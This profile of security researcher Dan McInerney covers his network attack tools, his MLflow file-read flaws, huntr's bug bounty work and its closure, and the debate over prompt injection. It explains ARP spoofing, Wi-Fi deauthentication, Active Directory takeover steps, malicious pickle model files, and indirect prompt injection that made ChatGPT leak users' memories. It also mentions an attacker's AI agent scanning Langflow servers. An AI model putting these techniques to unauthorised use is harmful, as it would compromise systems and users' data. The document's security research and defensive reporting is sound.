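# Dan McInerney: from penetration testing to machine learning security research

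## Who is Dan McInerney, and what did he do before machine learning?

Dan McInerney is an American security researcher who spent about a decade attacking corporate networks with their owners' permission and now works on AI security. He has been a Principal Machine Learning Engineer at the security company Palo Alto Networks since August 2025, according to Unit 42, the company's threat research group. Before that he worked at Protect AI, a Seattle company that sold security products for machine learning. There he looked for flaws in the tools other companies use to build AI systems, checked flaws that outsiders reported through the firm's huntr programme, and co-wrote Vulnhuntr, a program that uses a language model to find unknown flaws in Python code.

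Dan McInerney's career matters mostly because it links network penetration testing with machine learning security. Network testers had long experience breaking into companies, and McInerney was among those who applied that experience to machine learning software. Before the move, he wrote many tools, and thousands of people have bookmarked the attack programs he published between 2013 and 2018.

### The vocabulary of the work

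A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its configuration, that an attacker can use. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. Once someone reports a vulnerability, it may receive a CVE (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an entry with a unique number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

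Security researchers list CVEs in their biographies much as academics list publications. In a September 2023 press release, Protect AI credited McInerney with seven CVEs in AI tools and also advertised a conference talk about ten AI zero-days he had found. The two figures could both be correct, since some vulnerabilities don't get a CVE until well after they are discovered, and some never get one.

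Companies pay people to find security flaws in two main ways. A bug bounty is a standing offer to let any outside researcher look for flaws and to pay for each valid report. In a penetration test, an organisation hires a team to attack its systems for a fixed period, within agreed limits, so that it can find its weaknesses before criminals do.

Such a test follows a fairly standard order, and a two-day course that the security consultancy Coalfire (2018) announced for the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas follows it closely. The testers map the network and list its machines and services. They look for vulnerabilities, use one to get in, and crack whatever passwords they can collect. Once inside, they work out where they are in the network, gain greater privileges and move from machine to machine, until they can show the client how much harm a real intruder could have done.

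### From an iPod to Coalfire

McInerney came to security work late by the standards of the trade. In an interview for SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations*, he dated his start to 2011, when he was a 22-year-old psychology graduate on course for a career in business or marketing. He wanted to get more out of his iPod, so he spent eight hours jailbreaking it (removing the manufacturer's restrictions). At every point he saw about three possible moves and tried each, and the one that worked led to three more. He then studied for about twelve hours a day for a year, with some help from his parents, and got his first job in the technology industry. The penetration testing job came "a couple of years after that", which would put it at about 2014, though he gave no year.

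In the same interview, McInerney told SecurityWeek that hackers are basically puzzle solvers, and that technology is one of several fields where they do this. The usual account instead stresses curiosity about how things work. He also argued that law-abiding hackers have little right to claim better morals than criminal ones, because an American can earn a good living from authorised attacks at no risk, while a Russian with the same skills faces different pay and different odds of punishment. He guessed that most legal hackers would switch sides under Russian incentives, but he based this only on his impression of people he has known.

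Little is recorded about his decade of penetration testing. According to SANS, a security training organisation, he tested Fortune 500 companies. SANS doesn't name them, which is normal because testers usually owe their clients confidentiality. Coalfire is the only employer from those years that can be named with confidence. Coalfire (2018) described him as a Senior Security Consultant when it released his tool icebreaker on 15 March 2018.

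Two months later, on 18 May 2018, he presented the same work publicly in a talk called "Automahack" on the opening day of NolaCon, a hacker conference, according to InfoconDB's *NolaCon 2018*. He also gave the talk at CircleCity Con that year, according to a video post by Handelman (2018), *CircleCity Con 2018, Dan McInerney's 'Automahack'*. Protect AI later said he had studied attacks on 3D printing as a senior penetration tester and was a highly rated Black Hat instructor. Coalfire taught icebreaker at Black Hat on 4 and 5 August 2018, which would fit the claim that he taught there, but the course announcement lists no trainers.

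Several people share his name, but two good pieces of evidence link the network tester to the AI researcher. The DanMcInerney account on GitHub, where programmers publish code, displays icebreaker alongside Protect AI's collection of attacks on AI software. NolaCon's *All of our past speakers!* describes the 2018 speaker as a penetration tester of ten years who became Protect AI's Lead Threat Researcher.

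Protect AI first hired him as a Senior Security Engineer to lead its security team. By September 2023 he was its Lead AI Threat Researcher, and he spoke that month at ROOTCON, a hacker conference in the Philippines. He moved to Palo Alto Networks, which had bought Protect AI, in August 2025.

### The network tools

McInerney wrote his best-known programs in Python and released them for free on GitHub. Specialists already knew most of the techniques. His contribution was to combine the steps so that a tester could do in one go what had taken several separate programs and a lot of waiting.

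**LANs.py**, from January 2013, intercepts traffic on a local network such as the Wi-Fi of an office or café. To reach another machine on the network, a device needs that machine's hardware address, which it gets by broadcasting a request through the Address Resolution Protocol (ARP). ARP does not verify the replies. LANs.py sends false replies to one chosen device and to the router, so the traffic between them passes through the attacker's computer. According to the documentation in *LANs.py* on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open source software, the program can then display web addresses, searches, emails and passwords that travel without encryption, or insert code into the web pages that the victim opens. The insertion often fails, and McInerney chose to let a page through unaltered whenever something went wrong, because a broken page would alert the victim. He no longer maintains the program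 and recommends bettercap instead. Much of the web traffic that LANs.py could once read is now encrypted.

A year later, McInerney released **wifijammer**, which disconnects wireless devices. It forges the control message that a device or access point sends to end a Wi-Fi connection, rather than drowning the signal in noise as its name suggests. Under older versions of the Wi-Fi standard, neither side can verify who sent this message. The program listens on each channel in turn to find which devices are connected to which access points, then repeatedly sends forged messages in both directions. In the documentation reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *wifijammer*, McInerney estimated its range at about a block with a good wireless card. He also wrote that a tester might use it because people who lose their usual connection may join an access point the tester controls. WPA3, the current Wi-Fi security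 standard, prevents this forgery by requiring authentication for these messages.

**net-creds** (January 2015) reads network traffic, live or from a saved recording, and picks out passwords without interfering with the network. Older protocols for email, file transfer and remote login send usernames and passwords as readable text, so anyone who can see the traffic can read them. According to Ecosyste.ms' *net-creds*, the program reassembles messages that the network has split into fragments, and it recognises a service by the content of its traffic instead of its port, the number conventionally used to identify it. It also collects password hashes, which are scrambled forms of passwords. Nobody can simply unscramble a hash, but an attacker can scramble millions of guesses in the same way and look for a match.

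The most ambitious of the tools is **icebreaker**. Most large organisations manage their Windows users and computers through Microsoft's Active Directory, which groups them into a domain, and whoever becomes a domain administrator controls everything in it. The program is for a tester who has a connection to the internal network but no account in the domain. In the documentation on GitHub, McInerney set out five weaknesses that it tries in order:

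- Users choose predictable passwords. The program tries just two common ones on each account, because more attempts may lock the account.
- Some shared folders let anyone add files. A planted file can have an icon that is stored on the attacker's machine, and a Windows computer that fetches the icon sends its user's password hash along with the request.
- A Windows computer that cannot find a name on the network asks its neighbours, and it accepts an answer from any of them.
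- An attacker who sits between two computers can pass one user's login on to another machine, which lets the attacker in unless it requires signed messages.
- Windows machines accept directions to a name server over IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, from any machine on the local network.

These weaknesses come from people's habits, settings and old convenience features that Windows leaves switched on, and hardly any are programming errors that a software update would fix. McInerney noted that Active Directory networks are open to the IPv6 attack by default. Defending a network therefore means changing its configuration by requiring stronger passwords, signing messages and switching off protocols that nobody needs.

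Icebreaker tries to crack each captured hash with a list of about a million passwords, which McInerney cut down from 20 million by removing those that Active Directory's default rules don't allow. The program can then start Empire and DeathStar, two tools by other people, which take full control of the domain without further input. In the documentation, McInerney jokes that the tester should start the program on Monday morning and come back on Friday afternoon, and he warns that the IPv6 attack can disrupt the client's network. The NolaCon talk covered the same material and, according to the abstract in InfoconDB's *Automahack*, was to include a demonstration of going from no account to domain administrator.

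In the press release, McInerney argued that this kind of automation made Coalfire's own tests faster and that the free release gave other companies' security teams the same help. Coalfire published no measurements of the time saved. McInerney's argument also does not address the obvious objection that criminals can download the same program. The usual reply is that criminals already had the component tools and that defenders gain more from seeing an attack work. The first point is sound for icebreaker, because the programs it combines were already public.

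**msf-autoshell**, from October 2018, applies the same idea to known vulnerabilities. Testers commonly run a scanner such as Nessus, which produces a long report of machines with unpatched flaws. They then look up each finding in Metasploit, a library of ready-made attacks, and try the ones that match. McInerney's program reads the report and automates those last two steps. It shows the danger of slow patching, since a flaw stays open until someone installs the published fix. According to Ecosyste.ms' *msf-autoshell*, he left his unfinished early versions in the project so learners could see how he built it, and he thanked Coalfire for some of the development time.

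GitHub users can mark a project with a star, and the counts give a rough idea of how far each tool travelled.

| Tool | First published | Stars | Date of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANs.py | January 2013 | 2,558 | 18 January 2024 | Ecosyste.ms |
| wifijammer | January 2014 | 3,836 | 12 February 2024 | Ecosyste.ms |
| net-creds | January 2015 | 1,693 | 29 October 2024 | Ecosyste.ms |
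| icebreaker | by March 2018 | 1,159 | around the turn of 2023–24 | Good First Issue |
| msf-autoshell | October 2018 | 235 | 4 March 2025 | Ecosyste.ms |

The icebreaker figure comes from Good First Issue's undated page *DanMcInerney repositories*. That page lists three fewer stars for net-creds than the 1,593 Ecosyste.ms recorded on 24 January 2024, and the estimate in the table is based on this comparison.

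The GitHub star totals show that McInerney had an audience well beyond his colleagues, and that it lasted. His program net-creds gained 100 stars between January and October 2024, when it was nine years old. The totals are poor evidence of anything else, because starring a program takes one click and people star programs they never run. For example, wifijammer, a simple program with an obvious effect, has more than three times as many stars as icebreaker, which does far more. SANS places him among the 500 most-starred Python profiles on GitHub, but gives no date or ranking to check the claim against.

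### How long has he been doing this?

The published profiles disagree about the length of McInerney's career. In Protect AI's *Employee Spotlight*, which announced his hiring, he spoke of 15 years of hacking. The page is undated, but it must be from September 2023 or earlier, because he held a more senior title by then. He would therefore have started by 2008. But he told SecurityWeek that he knew next to nothing about computers before 2011, which leaves twelve years at most. The September 2023 press release added to the discrepancy by describing the 15 years as "red team security", a term for simulated attacks that normally implies professional work.

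SANS describes a decade of professional testing followed by four years as a machine learning engineer. Those 14 years don't seem to be a rounded version of the 15 given elsewhere, because the 15 had supposedly passed by the time he joined Protect AI, whereas the SANS total includes his time there. The SANS version does fit a start in 2011 if someone wrote it in about 2025 and counted the decade from his first hacking, not from his first testing job. In that case, he moved towards machine learning in about 2021, and his paid work as a tester lasted closer to seven years than ten. If he kept testing until Protect AI hired him, it lasted about nine.

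"About a decade" is therefore a fair estimate of his time as a network hacker, including his amateur years, and the 15 years look like an overstatement. NolaCon also gives a decade, but speakers usually supply their own biographies, so its agreement with SANS is weak extra evidence. The firmest dates come from the GitHub projects and the Coalfire announcement, which show that he was publishing attack tools by January 2013 and testing networks for a living by March 2018. SANS still lists him as the lead AI security researcher at Protect AI, though he has since moved to Palo Alto Networks.

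## Why did he move to machine learning, and where does he think AI systems are weak?

McInerney began studying machine learning a couple of years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and built small projects of his own as he learned. He said this in *AI Threat Research*, an episode of Protect AI's MLSecOps podcast from about March 2024. That means he started in about 2020, when he was probably still testing networks for a living. Protect AI launched in December 2022, and by March 2023 he had joined it and was publishing research there.

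When Protect AI announced the hiring, McInerney compared the work to being one of the first hackers in the web boom of the 2000s, when security was an afterthought and anyone with time and skill could make remarkable discoveries just by looking. He also wanted other testers who break into companies to look for trained models and datasets, in addition to the credit card numbers, financial data and trade secrets they usually seek.

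### The MLflow research

His first published target at Protect AI was MLflow. Data scientists train a model many times with different data and settings, and MLflow records which attempt gave which result. It also stores the finished models and lets a team browse them on a web page. The data company Databricks created it in 2018 and released the code for free. Protect AI's *AIØD* put MLflow's downloads at over 13 million a month and named Red Hat, Intel and Siemens among its users.

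McInerney's Protect AI post *Hacking AI* (6 March 2023) describes how to take models from MLflow without exploiting any programming error. MLflow had no login by default and no built-in way to add one. Anyone who could reach the server could open its web page, pick an experiment and click the download button. An intruder would get the models, the training data if the team kept it there, and file locations that showed where else to look.

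This weakness had no CVE number or severity score, because the software was working as its developers intended. They had relied on the surrounding network to keep strangers out. McInerney argued that a firewall is not enough, since an attacker can get behind it if one employee falls for a phishing email. He recommended "zero trust", which requires every user to prove who they are and get explicit permission for each thing they open. At the time there was no update to install, so a company had to put its own access controls in front of MLflow.

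He also released DLflow, a program that downloads everything stored on an MLflow server, so that testers with little knowledge of machine learning could show clients the problem. It followed the same approach as his network tools. Common network scanners did not recognise MLflow in early 2023, so a security team could easily have a server full of valuable models without knowing it.

The more serious flaw became public on 23 March 2023 as CVE-2023-1177. It was a local file include, which lets an outsider read private files on a server. Protect AI's *Hacking AI* (2023), another post with the same main title, describes how the company's testers found it through ordinary web testing. They ran MLflow on McInerney's computer and used Burp Suite, a program that records the messages between a browser and a server and lets a tester alter them.

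When they registered a model, the browser sent the server a storage location that the web page didn't display. They replaced it with the location of McInerney's private SSH key, a file that works like a password for logging in to a computer remotely. The server accepted the change but returned nothing useful. Then they noticed an error in the log from an undocumented MLflow download command.

MLflow's documented download command checked for attempts to leave the permitted folder, and the testers had already failed to get around that check. The undocumented command had no such check. It looked for a named file in the folder recorded as the model's storage location, which a user could choose. The testers had entered a file where a folder was required. Once they corrected this, the server returned the key.

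The developers had therefore protected one command and overlooked another that did nearly the same job. An attacker with no account could read any file that MLflow could read, including SSH keys and passwords for cloud services, and could then log in and run programs. Vulners' *CVE-2023-1177* lists a severity of 9.8 out of 10, while press coverage reproduced by Protect AI gives 10. MLflow 2.2.1 fixed the flaw. At the same time, Protect AI reported a less serious flaw, CVE-2023-1176, which revealed only whether a particular file existed.

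Protect AI found more than 800 MLflow servers open to the internet. GitLab's *CVE-2023-1177* (2023) makes clear that companies that had already restricted access to their servers were much safer, so the number of downloads greatly overstates the number of easy targets.

On 5 June McInerney returned to MLflow in Protect AI's *Hacking AI* (2023), because two other people had found ways around the fix. The huntr user @iamnoooob reported the first bypass on 27 March, four days after the original flaw became public. The fix rejected storage locations that began at the top of the server's file system, but it missed the same locations written with a redundant character, so an attacker could again read files across the whole server.

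The GitHub user @pakesson-truesec reported the second on 20 April. It affected only the separate server where some companies keep their MLflow files. The attacker started with an acceptable address and added steps at the end that led back out of the permitted folder. In both cases the developers had tried to recognise bad addresses by how they were written. It is safer to work out where an address really leads and then check whether the user may go there.

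McInerney gave no CVE numbers or severity scores for the two bypasses. He wrote in his June post that version 2.2.3 stopped all the publicly known attacks, but this may have been wrong, and readers who upgraded only to 2.2.3 could have remained exposed. GitHub Advisory Database's *Remote file access vulnerability in `mlflow server` and `mlflow ui` CLIs* (2023) describes a critical flaw "very similar" to CVE-2023-1177 in every version before 2.3.1, which came out on 27 April. The date fits the second bypass, though the advisory doesn't link the two.

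### ai-exploits and ChatGPT's API

Protect AI later gathered attacks on AI software into a free collection called ai-exploits. It contains Metasploit modules, which let testers find out how much damage a flaw allows, and scanning templates, which help defenders find affected machines. According to Protect AI's *ShadowRay*, many professional scanners had no checks for these flaws. The company started the collection after disagreeing with the developers of Ray, another AI tool, about whether Ray's weaknesses counted as vulnerabilities.

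McInerney also tested ChatGPT through its API (application programming interface), which other programs use to send it requests. In Huntr's *Advanced API Attacks in ChatGPT*, he described noticing one reply of unusual length while watching thousands of automated test messages. He found that he could pack several requests into one, and the front-end server would separate them and pass them on individually.

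This let him exceed a limit of 20 requests a minute on one model, and he received 24 valid answers in 20 seconds. He suspected that the same quirk might send one user's answers to another, but he couldn't show it. OpenAI decided the quirk was not a vulnerability. The work illustrates his method well, but its results were weak because the only harm he demonstrated was some extra use of the service.

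### "API security is AI security"

McInerney said on the podcast that customers usually began by asking what would happen if they introduced a language model. They had often heard about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a model's input to make it follow the attacker's instructions. He thought the attack got so much press because it was new, but said that in practice "you're not going to get your network hacked through your LLM".

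He reasoned that people need some way to reach a model, so a company has to put an API or a website in front of it. That software has the same kinds of flaws as any other web software, and attackers already know how to exploit them. "API security is AI security essentially at this point," he said. His colleague Marcello Salvati agreed "to an extent", but was more worried about attacks through the outside software a company depends on.

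McInerney recommended an ordinary penetration test that starts inside the machine learning team. The company gives the tester a standard engineer's laptop and sees how far they can get. The tester will probably find small web servers that the engineers set up to make their work easier and that nobody has tested. Through one of these, the tester may be able to read private files and soon reach the accounting department's systems. He thought tests of the model itself were also useful, but expected them to matter less.

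He didn't blame developers for the state of the software. A company that delays a product to test it may lose the market to a faster rival, and some popular tools began as side projects that somebody just put online. He suggested giving engineers a week to install whatever they want, then testing it all and deciding what to keep.

He also noticed that many of the machine learning engineers he met had studied statistics or machine learning and stayed in that field. In the rest of the software industry, people move between programming, running networks and testing them, which teaches them some security. This was his impression, and he offered no figures.

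The evidence for this argument has weaknesses. McInerney spent much of his time checking reports to huntr, which paid for flaws in open source tools, not for attacks on models, so its reports were bound to make the tools look like the main problem. He also pointed out that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded prompt injection. This is poor evidence that prompt injection is a minor problem, because a company might exclude a problem that is hard to fix.

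### Attacks on Ray, Langflow and MLflow

Later attacks on AI software give the argument much better support. Ray is an open source framework that spreads AI work across many machines. In 2023, at the suggestion of the researcher Sierra Haex, Haex and McInerney spent an afternoon examining it and found several serious flaws in less than an hour. Protect AI credits Haex with the most important one, which let anyone who could reach Ray's control panel run code without logging in. The two researchers reported the flaws through huntr, and the security firm Bishop Fox also reported flaws in Ray around that time.

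Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed four of the five reported vulnerabilities. It disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, arguing that Ray exists to run code and that users must keep it on a protected network. That is a reasonable description of the design, but many users did not protect Ray this way. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay* notes that even the official guide to one common installation type encouraged people to expose the control panel to every network. Many security scanners also ignored the flaw because it was disputed.

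Oligo found hundreds of hacked Ray clusters, each made up of many machines. The intruders got in without having to trick a model. They mostly used the expensive processors to mine cryptocurrency, but they could also access passwords, company databases and working models. The earliest attack Oligo traced dates from 5 September 2023, before the researchers' findings became public. Oligo called it the first known case of attackers exploiting flaws in AI infrastructure.

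Attackers were still exploiting the same weakness two years later. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes new attackers who used Ray's scheduling features to spread from machine to machine. It reports more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. That figure includes servers that weren't hacked and some decoys set up by researchers.

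In 2026, attackers targeted Langflow, a visual tool for building AI applications. McInerney's program Vulnhuntr had earlier found flaws in Langflow. The tool lets people share a chatbot publicly, and a flaw in this feature, CVE-2026-33017, let any visitor run code on the server. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the first attack came about 20 hours after the flaw was announced on 17 March, although nobody had yet published a working exploit. Sysdig observed the attacks on decoy servers, where intruders searched for passwords and keys, so its findings show how fast attackers moved but not how many companies they harmed.

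The number of victims may have been small. Unit 42 found that in May an attacker's AI agent located 84 Langflow servers and identified one running a vulnerable version. The agent failed to break in because the server lacked the settings the attack required. But attackers kept trying other flaws. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) recorded attempts from 275 internet addresses to read private files from Langflow in the second half of August, through the same general type of flaw that McInerney had reported in MLflow. Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) reported that by 1 September hackers were also exploiting CVE-2026-0768, another flaw that let them run code without an account.

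On 19 August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an MLflow flaw, CVE-2026-64849, to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to the Canadian Cyber Centre's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026). The mistake resembled those of 2023. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), MLflow checked the web address a user supplied but then followed redirects to other addresses without properly checking them. An outsider with no account could use this to reach a company's internal services. Version 3.15.0 fixed the flaw.

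### The case against him

These cases support McInerney's view of how attackers usually get in, but they don't show that prompt injection is harmless. It has become more dangerous as companies have given models access to private data and tools. In 2024 he was mainly discussing customer service chatbots. Hijacking a chatbot that can only talk does limited damage, but a hijacked AI agent that can read files or send messages may do those things for the attacker.

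Tenable's *HackedGPT* documented seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, some of which worked on GPT-5. Several relied on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while helping someone else. An attacker could extract private information from a user's chat history and saved memories. In some cases the victim only had to ask ChatGPT a question. McInerney's recommended test of the engineers' network would probably have missed these attacks, because the attacker never needs to enter that network.

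Tenable's researchers demonstrated what an attacker could do, whereas criminals actually broke into Ray servers. This gives McInerney's view limited support, because mining cryptocurrency on a hijacked processor leaves obvious traces, while a model that leaks someone's data may leave very few.

Prompt injection is also harder to fix. MLflow's developers could close each hole with an update once they understood it, but no equivalent update exists for a model that confuses content with instructions. Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, reported that Mick McNeil, whose company Deliverance AI sells controls for AI agents, conceded that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". His company instead limits what an agent can reach and can require a person to approve important steps.

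Some recent flaws combine both kinds of risk. Lahav (2026), in *Breaking AI Orchestration, Part 1*, first studied Langflow as a web application, much as McInerney would advise, and found three flaws unrelated to its AI features. The fourth involved chatbots that answer questions about uploaded documents. An attacker could upload an archive that made Langflow add one of the server's private files to the chatbot's library, then ask the chatbot what the file contained.

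In version 3.9.0, MLflow's AI assistant failed to check properly which websites were sending it requests. A malicious web page could therefore change the assistant's settings on a visitor's computer and run commands through its coding agent, according to Shodan's *CVE-2026-2611*. An attacker could get in through an ordinary web flaw, as McInerney had predicted.

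## What did he do at huntr, and what became of it?

Adam Nygate, not McInerney, started huntr in 2020 as a bug bounty for all open source software. By 2022 it was the world's fifth-largest issuer of CVE numbers, according to Protect AI. Protect AI bought the platform and relaunched it for AI software in August 2023, when its network had more than ten thousand researchers. The first contest offered $50,000 for work on Transformers, a widely used library from the AI company Hugging Face.

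At huntr, McInerney mainly triaged reports, checking whether each one described a real vulnerability and how serious it was. He shared this work with Marcello Salvati, and both did their own research when they had time. There is no published count of the reports he judged.

### From report to payment

Huntr's *Participation Guidelines*, from the years when Protect AI owned the platform, explained how to report a vulnerability, such as a flaw that let strangers overwrite files on an AI tool's server. The researcher filled in a form, explained exactly how they had installed the tool, and attached a proof of concept, which could be a short program that carried out the attack on their own copy. Only the researcher, the tool's maintainers and huntr's staff could see the report.

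Huntr then asked the maintainers whether the vulnerability was real. If they didn't answer, huntr's own team decided within 45 days. Salvati described the order a little differently on the podcast, saying that he and McInerney looked at each report first. They may have screened reports before the maintainers judged them.

Researchers earned a bounty for each confirmed report and, where appropriate, a CVE. Whoever wrote the fix also earned a bounty, which gave unpaid maintainers a reason to act. Huntr paid bounties once a month and published each confirmed report 90 days after submission unless the maintainers asked for more time.

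The hard part of triage was deciding which real flaws mattered. In its guidelines, huntr told researchers to consider whether attackers were likely to use the flaw and whether it affected a significant share of the tool's users. If the maintainers didn't respond and the report showed no clear harm, huntr marked it "informative". Reports of missing limits on how often someone can send requests usually got the same label, so McInerney's own ChatGPT finding would probably have got it too.

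McInerney said on the podcast that maintainers fixed nearly all the reported flaws, though they had no legal duty to fix any. Ayala and Garcia's independent study of 6,427 huntr reports, *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (2025), contradicts him. Of the AI vulnerabilities with a severity rating, 49.5% remained unfixed after huntr had published them. For other software, maintainers had fixed 99.7%.

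McInerney spoke in early 2024 and the study ran to February 2025, so the rate may have worsened after he spoke. Some maintainers may also have fixed flaws without telling huntr. But for his claim to hold, these explanations would have to account for about half of all cases, so it was probably too optimistic. The contrast with other software is less reliable, because those reports date from 2021 to 2023 and huntr may have handled publication differently then.

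Ayala and Garcia also found that 44.4% of the CVEs for AI software were missing from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government catalogue that feeds many automatic alerts. A company could therefore run a tool with a published flaw and get no warning. As a partial remedy, McInerney had suggested on the podcast that security chiefs could watch huntr's page of published reports to see whether a tool they used was attracting a lot of findings.

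### Teaching newcomers

McInerney also recruited hackers. In his ROOTCON talk on 29 September 2023, "AI's Underbelly: The Zero-Day Goldmine", he promised tips and targets and explained how to earn money from bug bounties. He and Salvati presented *Between Two Vulns*, a short show about flaws that huntr's users had found. It had two episodes by about March 2024. He also wrote huntr's beginner's guide, which covered the basics of web and API security and the most common flaws.

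McInerney told newcomers that they needed to know very little machine learning, and Salvati estimated that 99% of huntr's targets were ordinary web applications and network services. McInerney gave practical advice on the podcast and explained his reasons for most of it.

He would begin with Hacktivity, huntr's page of published reports, which show attacks that succeeded against real software and often how the researcher found them. Beginners often start instead with a general reference work and get lost among hundreds of variations on one attack, without knowing which work.

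McInerney next advised newcomers to choose a project with a web interface and read its code. Many bounties cover commercial products whose code is secret, so testers who see something odd have to guess the cause. Everything on huntr was open source, so testers could look it up. In Huntr's *Unlocking Bug Bounty Success*, McInerney later added that learning one project very well is better than trying many.

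He recommended scanning the code with a static analysis tool, which examines a program without running it, but warned against trusting the results. He said that 99% of the findings from one such tool, Snyk, were only warnings, and that many people reported flaws that didn't exist because Snyk had flagged them as possible. A cluster of warnings is still a useful sign of where to look.

The best places to look were file uploads and downloads. An ordinary website might accept a photograph and store it safely, but a machine learning tool has to take in large amounts of data, train a model on it, save the model and load it again later. At each step an attacker may be able to read a private file, overwrite an important one or plant a malicious one.

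The huntr data support this advice. The most common type of flaw Ayala and Garcia found in AI software, at 11.3% of the total, was path traversal, in which an attacker manipulates a file's address to get out of the permitted folder. But this evidence isn't fully independent of McInerney, because huntr's researchers may have found these flaws by following his advice.

His recruiting also had a downside for maintainers. He told podcast listeners that CVEs looked phenomenal on a CV, and the ROOTCON talk advertised financial gain. For *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports*, Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2025) surveyed and interviewed maintainers, most of them recruited through huntr. The maintainers' worst problems were the pressure to review reports and hunters who cared mainly about money or CVEs. But they counted rewards for valid reports among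 a platform's most helpful features, so they didn't object to incentives as such. They especially valued being able to discuss a flaw privately before it became public.

### When a model file is the weapon

Huntr later began paying for model file vulnerabilities, flaws that let a trained model's file do harm when a program loads it. Python's pickle format is the simplest example. Pickle saves the objects that make up a model to a file that someone can store or share. The file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call functions, so an attacker can add a call that runs a command of their choice.

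The victim only has to load the file, because the command runs while Python is still rebuilding the model. The model may then work normally, so nothing looks wrong. Criminals already use this method. Rapid7, a security company, found pickle-based model files on Hugging Face's public site that installed programs for remotely controlling the victim's computer.

This danger was so familiar that huntr's ordinary programme usually didn't treat a program as vulnerable because it could load pickle files on someone's own computer. It made an exception for servers that accepted such files from strangers over a network. The separate model file programme was broader. In *New top bounty*, huntr offered up to $1,500 for flaws involving pickle and up to $3,000 for other formats, and also covered backdoors, meaning harmful behaviour deliberately hidden in a model. The bounty for pickle was probably lower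 because people already knew so much about it.

McInerney recommended that researchers start with Huntr's *How to Hunt Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Model File Formats*, and he discussed the new programme with Salvati in MLSecOps Podcast's *AI Security*. He argued that researchers had studied web software heavily but had hardly looked at the programs that load models. The guide covers three formats besides pickle:

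- A GGUF file states near its beginning how many entries of descriptive information it contains. If the loading program trusts a false number, it can write past the end of the memory it has set aside, which may let an attacker take control.
- Keras models can include "Lambda layers", in which a developer puts their own Python code. The guide's advice is to treat such a model like any other script from a stranger.
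- ONNX models can call for custom operations written in a faster language such as C++. Loading one may mean running someone else's program.

The GGUF format doesn't need to run any code. The danger comes from a mistake in the program that reads it, which an update can correct. Keras and ONNX, by contrast, allow custom code on purpose because some developers need it. A company that wants to keep that feature has to decide whose models it trusts, or run them where they can't do much damage.

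### The end of the open source programme

Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced on 28 April that it had agreed to buy Protect AI. It completed the purchase on 22 July and planned to build Protect AI's technology into Prisma AIRS, its own AI security platform (Palo Alto Networks, *Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle*, 2025). The deal included huntr. McInerney and Nygate both moved to Palo Alto Networks, where Nygate is a product manager (Palo Alto Networks, *Adam Nygate*).

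Less than a year later, huntr closed the programme McInerney had triaged reports for. Its FAQ set 30 June 2026 as the last day to submit new reports on open source software and 31 July as the day huntr would lock all such reports. Any report the staff hadn't finished with by then would stay private, and its author would get nothing.

That deadline was harsh for late entrants. In Ayala and Garcia's data, only about 3% of reports on AI software completed review within a month, and the average review took 85.7 days. Unless huntr worked much faster in its last weeks, most people who submitted a valid report in June were not paid.

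By then huntr had lost the cooperation of the Apache Software Foundation, the organisation behind Kafka, Airflow and many other open source projects. Huntr had offered bounties for flaws in some of these projects, and Apache's security team had occasionally looked at the reports as a courtesy, but in April 2026 the team decided to stop.

The Apache Software Foundation's *huntr.com discontinued* explains that the number of reports had risen sharply while their quality had dropped just as sharply. It suggests the closure of other bounty programmes and the spread of language models as possible causes. Most reports now involved a language model, whether or not they came through huntr, but those from huntr seemed especially "sloppy". Huntr also lacked a good API for managing them. Apache told huntr about its decision and got no reply.

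Apache's workload had grown. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security Team* (2026) minutes record 85 security reports in November 2025 and 515 in April 2026. The minutes don't count huntr's reports separately, so we can't tell from them how much of the increase came from huntr. The total rose again to 739 in May, after the decision to leave, which suggests that huntr was only part of a much larger problem.

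Apache didn't object to AI in itself, either. In August 2026 it used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to scan 230 of its own code repositories (Apache Software Foundation, *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, 2026). A project that runs its own scan can choose when to do it and prepare for the results, but with a bounty, someone has to read however many reports strangers send.

Other programmes had the same trouble. ITPro's *Curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* describes how plausible but worthless AI-written reports wasted the time of the people who maintain curl, a common data transfer tool. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 Google suspended its bounty for open source software until 2027 because it was receiving a growing number of automated submissions, most of them invalid.

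Huntr's explanation partly agrees with Apache's. In the FAQ, Huntr gives the burden of triage on maintainers as a major reason for the change, and in *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* it also complains of delays, duplicate reports and arguments over severity. It doesn't blame AI-written reports in either. Huntr had itself encouraged some use of AI. McInerney advised researchers to ask language models for ways around a program's defences, and the platform promoted Vulnhuntr as a way to get a first CVE. He had also warned researchers not to trust automated findings, and there is no evidence that his advice produced the bad reports.

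The platform has run competitions since 12 June 2026. Entrants attack an AI agent built by huntr, such as a mock stockbroker's assistant, and try to make it do something forbidden. Software checks immediately whether they succeed, so no maintainer has to read submissions. One contest offered $15,000 in prizes for extracting secrets from three agents by 14 September. Its one hard rule was "Humans only" (Huntr, 2026).

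These contests reward attacks on models, which McInerney had considered less urgent than flaws in the surrounding software. They also produce less public knowledge, because Huntr's *Participation Terms* require entrants to give Palo Alto Networks the rights to their work and not disclose it to anyone else. The company sells protection for AI agents, so it has an obvious commercial use for new attacks, although it hasn't given this as a reason for closing the old programme.

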